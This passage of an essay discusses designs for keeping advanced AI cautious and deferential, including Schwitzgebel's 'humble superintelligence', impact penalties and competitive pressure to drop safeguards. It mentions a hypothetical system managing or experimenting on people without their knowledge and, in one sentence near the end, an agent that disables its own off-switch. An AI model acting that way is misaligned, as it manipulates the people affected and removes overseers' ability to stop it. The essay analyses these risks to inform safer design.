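In *Humble Superintelligence*, Eric Schwitzgebel proposes making deference part of the system's character so that it doesn't fade. He thinks designers could make a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral, meaning that it seeks others' support before it acts. His model of humility is a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than any student but accepts that a student may be right on some point. A system with no equals could practice this humility by imagining another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

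The case for multilateralism is that if any agent can take an action alone, the most enthusiastic agent decides for everyone. Suppose 100 systems could each release the alga, and each has an independent one per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should. The chance that at least one releases it is 63 per cent. If a majority had to agree, a mistaken release would almost never happen.

As with the voting monitors discussed earlier, this holds only if the systems' errors are unrelated. Schwitzgebel suggests consulting both people and superintelligences with different designs, which would help keep their errors unrelated. He also rules out manipulation, so the system would have to present both sides of the argument instead of steering people toward approval. But requiring approval protects the fishermen less against a mistake that everyone shares than against a system that ignores their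 interests.

Schwitzgebel cites two precedents. Edmund Burke, the critic of the French Revolution, preferred gradual change because existing institutions had proved themselves over time. Ancient Daoism, as Schwitzgebel reads it, values the patterns of the world for themselves and avoids intruding on them. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals, and leave them alone.

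The main objections in the comments were to the second precedent. Jared Harris welcomed humility towards other people but thought the Daoist attitude unstable, because it could turn into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the people who live there, or into managing them so discreetly that they believe they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment went further and argued that a nature lover's attitude gives a system almost unlimited licence to experiment on people or manage them. Conservationists, for example, cull deer. A system that must persuade people has less licence to do such things than one that only appreciates them.

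### Rivals, and the danger of holding back

All these designs give something up, so a competitor could gain by leaving them out. They also assume that holding back is fairly safe.

| Design | What a rival gains by dropping it | When holding back does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant control with a fallback | Slightly larger energy savings | The old controls can't handle the conditions |
| Impact penalty | Large and profitable changes | A disaster is already under way |
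| Uncertainty about the objective | Faster decisions | People answer too late or refuse by mistake |
| Humble superintelligence | Freedom to act without agreement | A few objectors block an urgent rescue |

Competition is least likely to remove the safeguards on a cooling plant. Google would lose its own servers if the cooling failed, so it has a commercial reason to keep the safeguards even if they reduce its savings. The company running the carbon programme might lose little if the fishery died, and an impact penalty would protect mainly other people. Unless a law or agreement also bound its rivals, the company would have good reason to weaken the penalty, and the rush to compete would add to the pressure. Schwitzgebel's essay doesn't discuss competition between developers, but a multilateral system would be at a particular disadvantage because it would wait for agreement while a rival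 system acted without it.

A system that holds back in a data centre must still keep the cooling on, because the servers would soon overheat without it. It therefore falls back on a set of rules that keeps the plant running, but nobody has such rules for a dying sea.

An impact penalty can even prevent a rescue. Suppose that four of the five auxiliary goals in the earlier example need a living sea. If the programme does nothing, the sea dies and only one goal remains attainable. If it saves the sea, all five remain attainable. Attainable utility preservation counts the four extra goals as a large effect, with a scaled penalty of 4 ÷ 1, or 4. With λ at 0.67, the deduction is about 2.7, more than a reward of 1 for the rescue, so the programme lets the sea die. Relative reachability would allow the rescue because it counts only losses, but that is also why it allowed the agent to disable its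 off-switch.

Requiring unanimous agreement has a similar drawback. If all 100 systems had to consent, and each had a one per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a good rescue 63 per cent of the time. A majority vote would rarely block a good action or approve a bad one if the voters' mistakes were independent, but it would still take time.

A designer can reduce this problem by preparing fallbacks before an emergency. The carbon programme's operators could agree in advance who may authorise a rescue and which steps need no further approval. Those steps should be ones the operators can stop. For example, they might pump oxygen into part of the deep water and watch what happens, while keeping the alga in its tanks.
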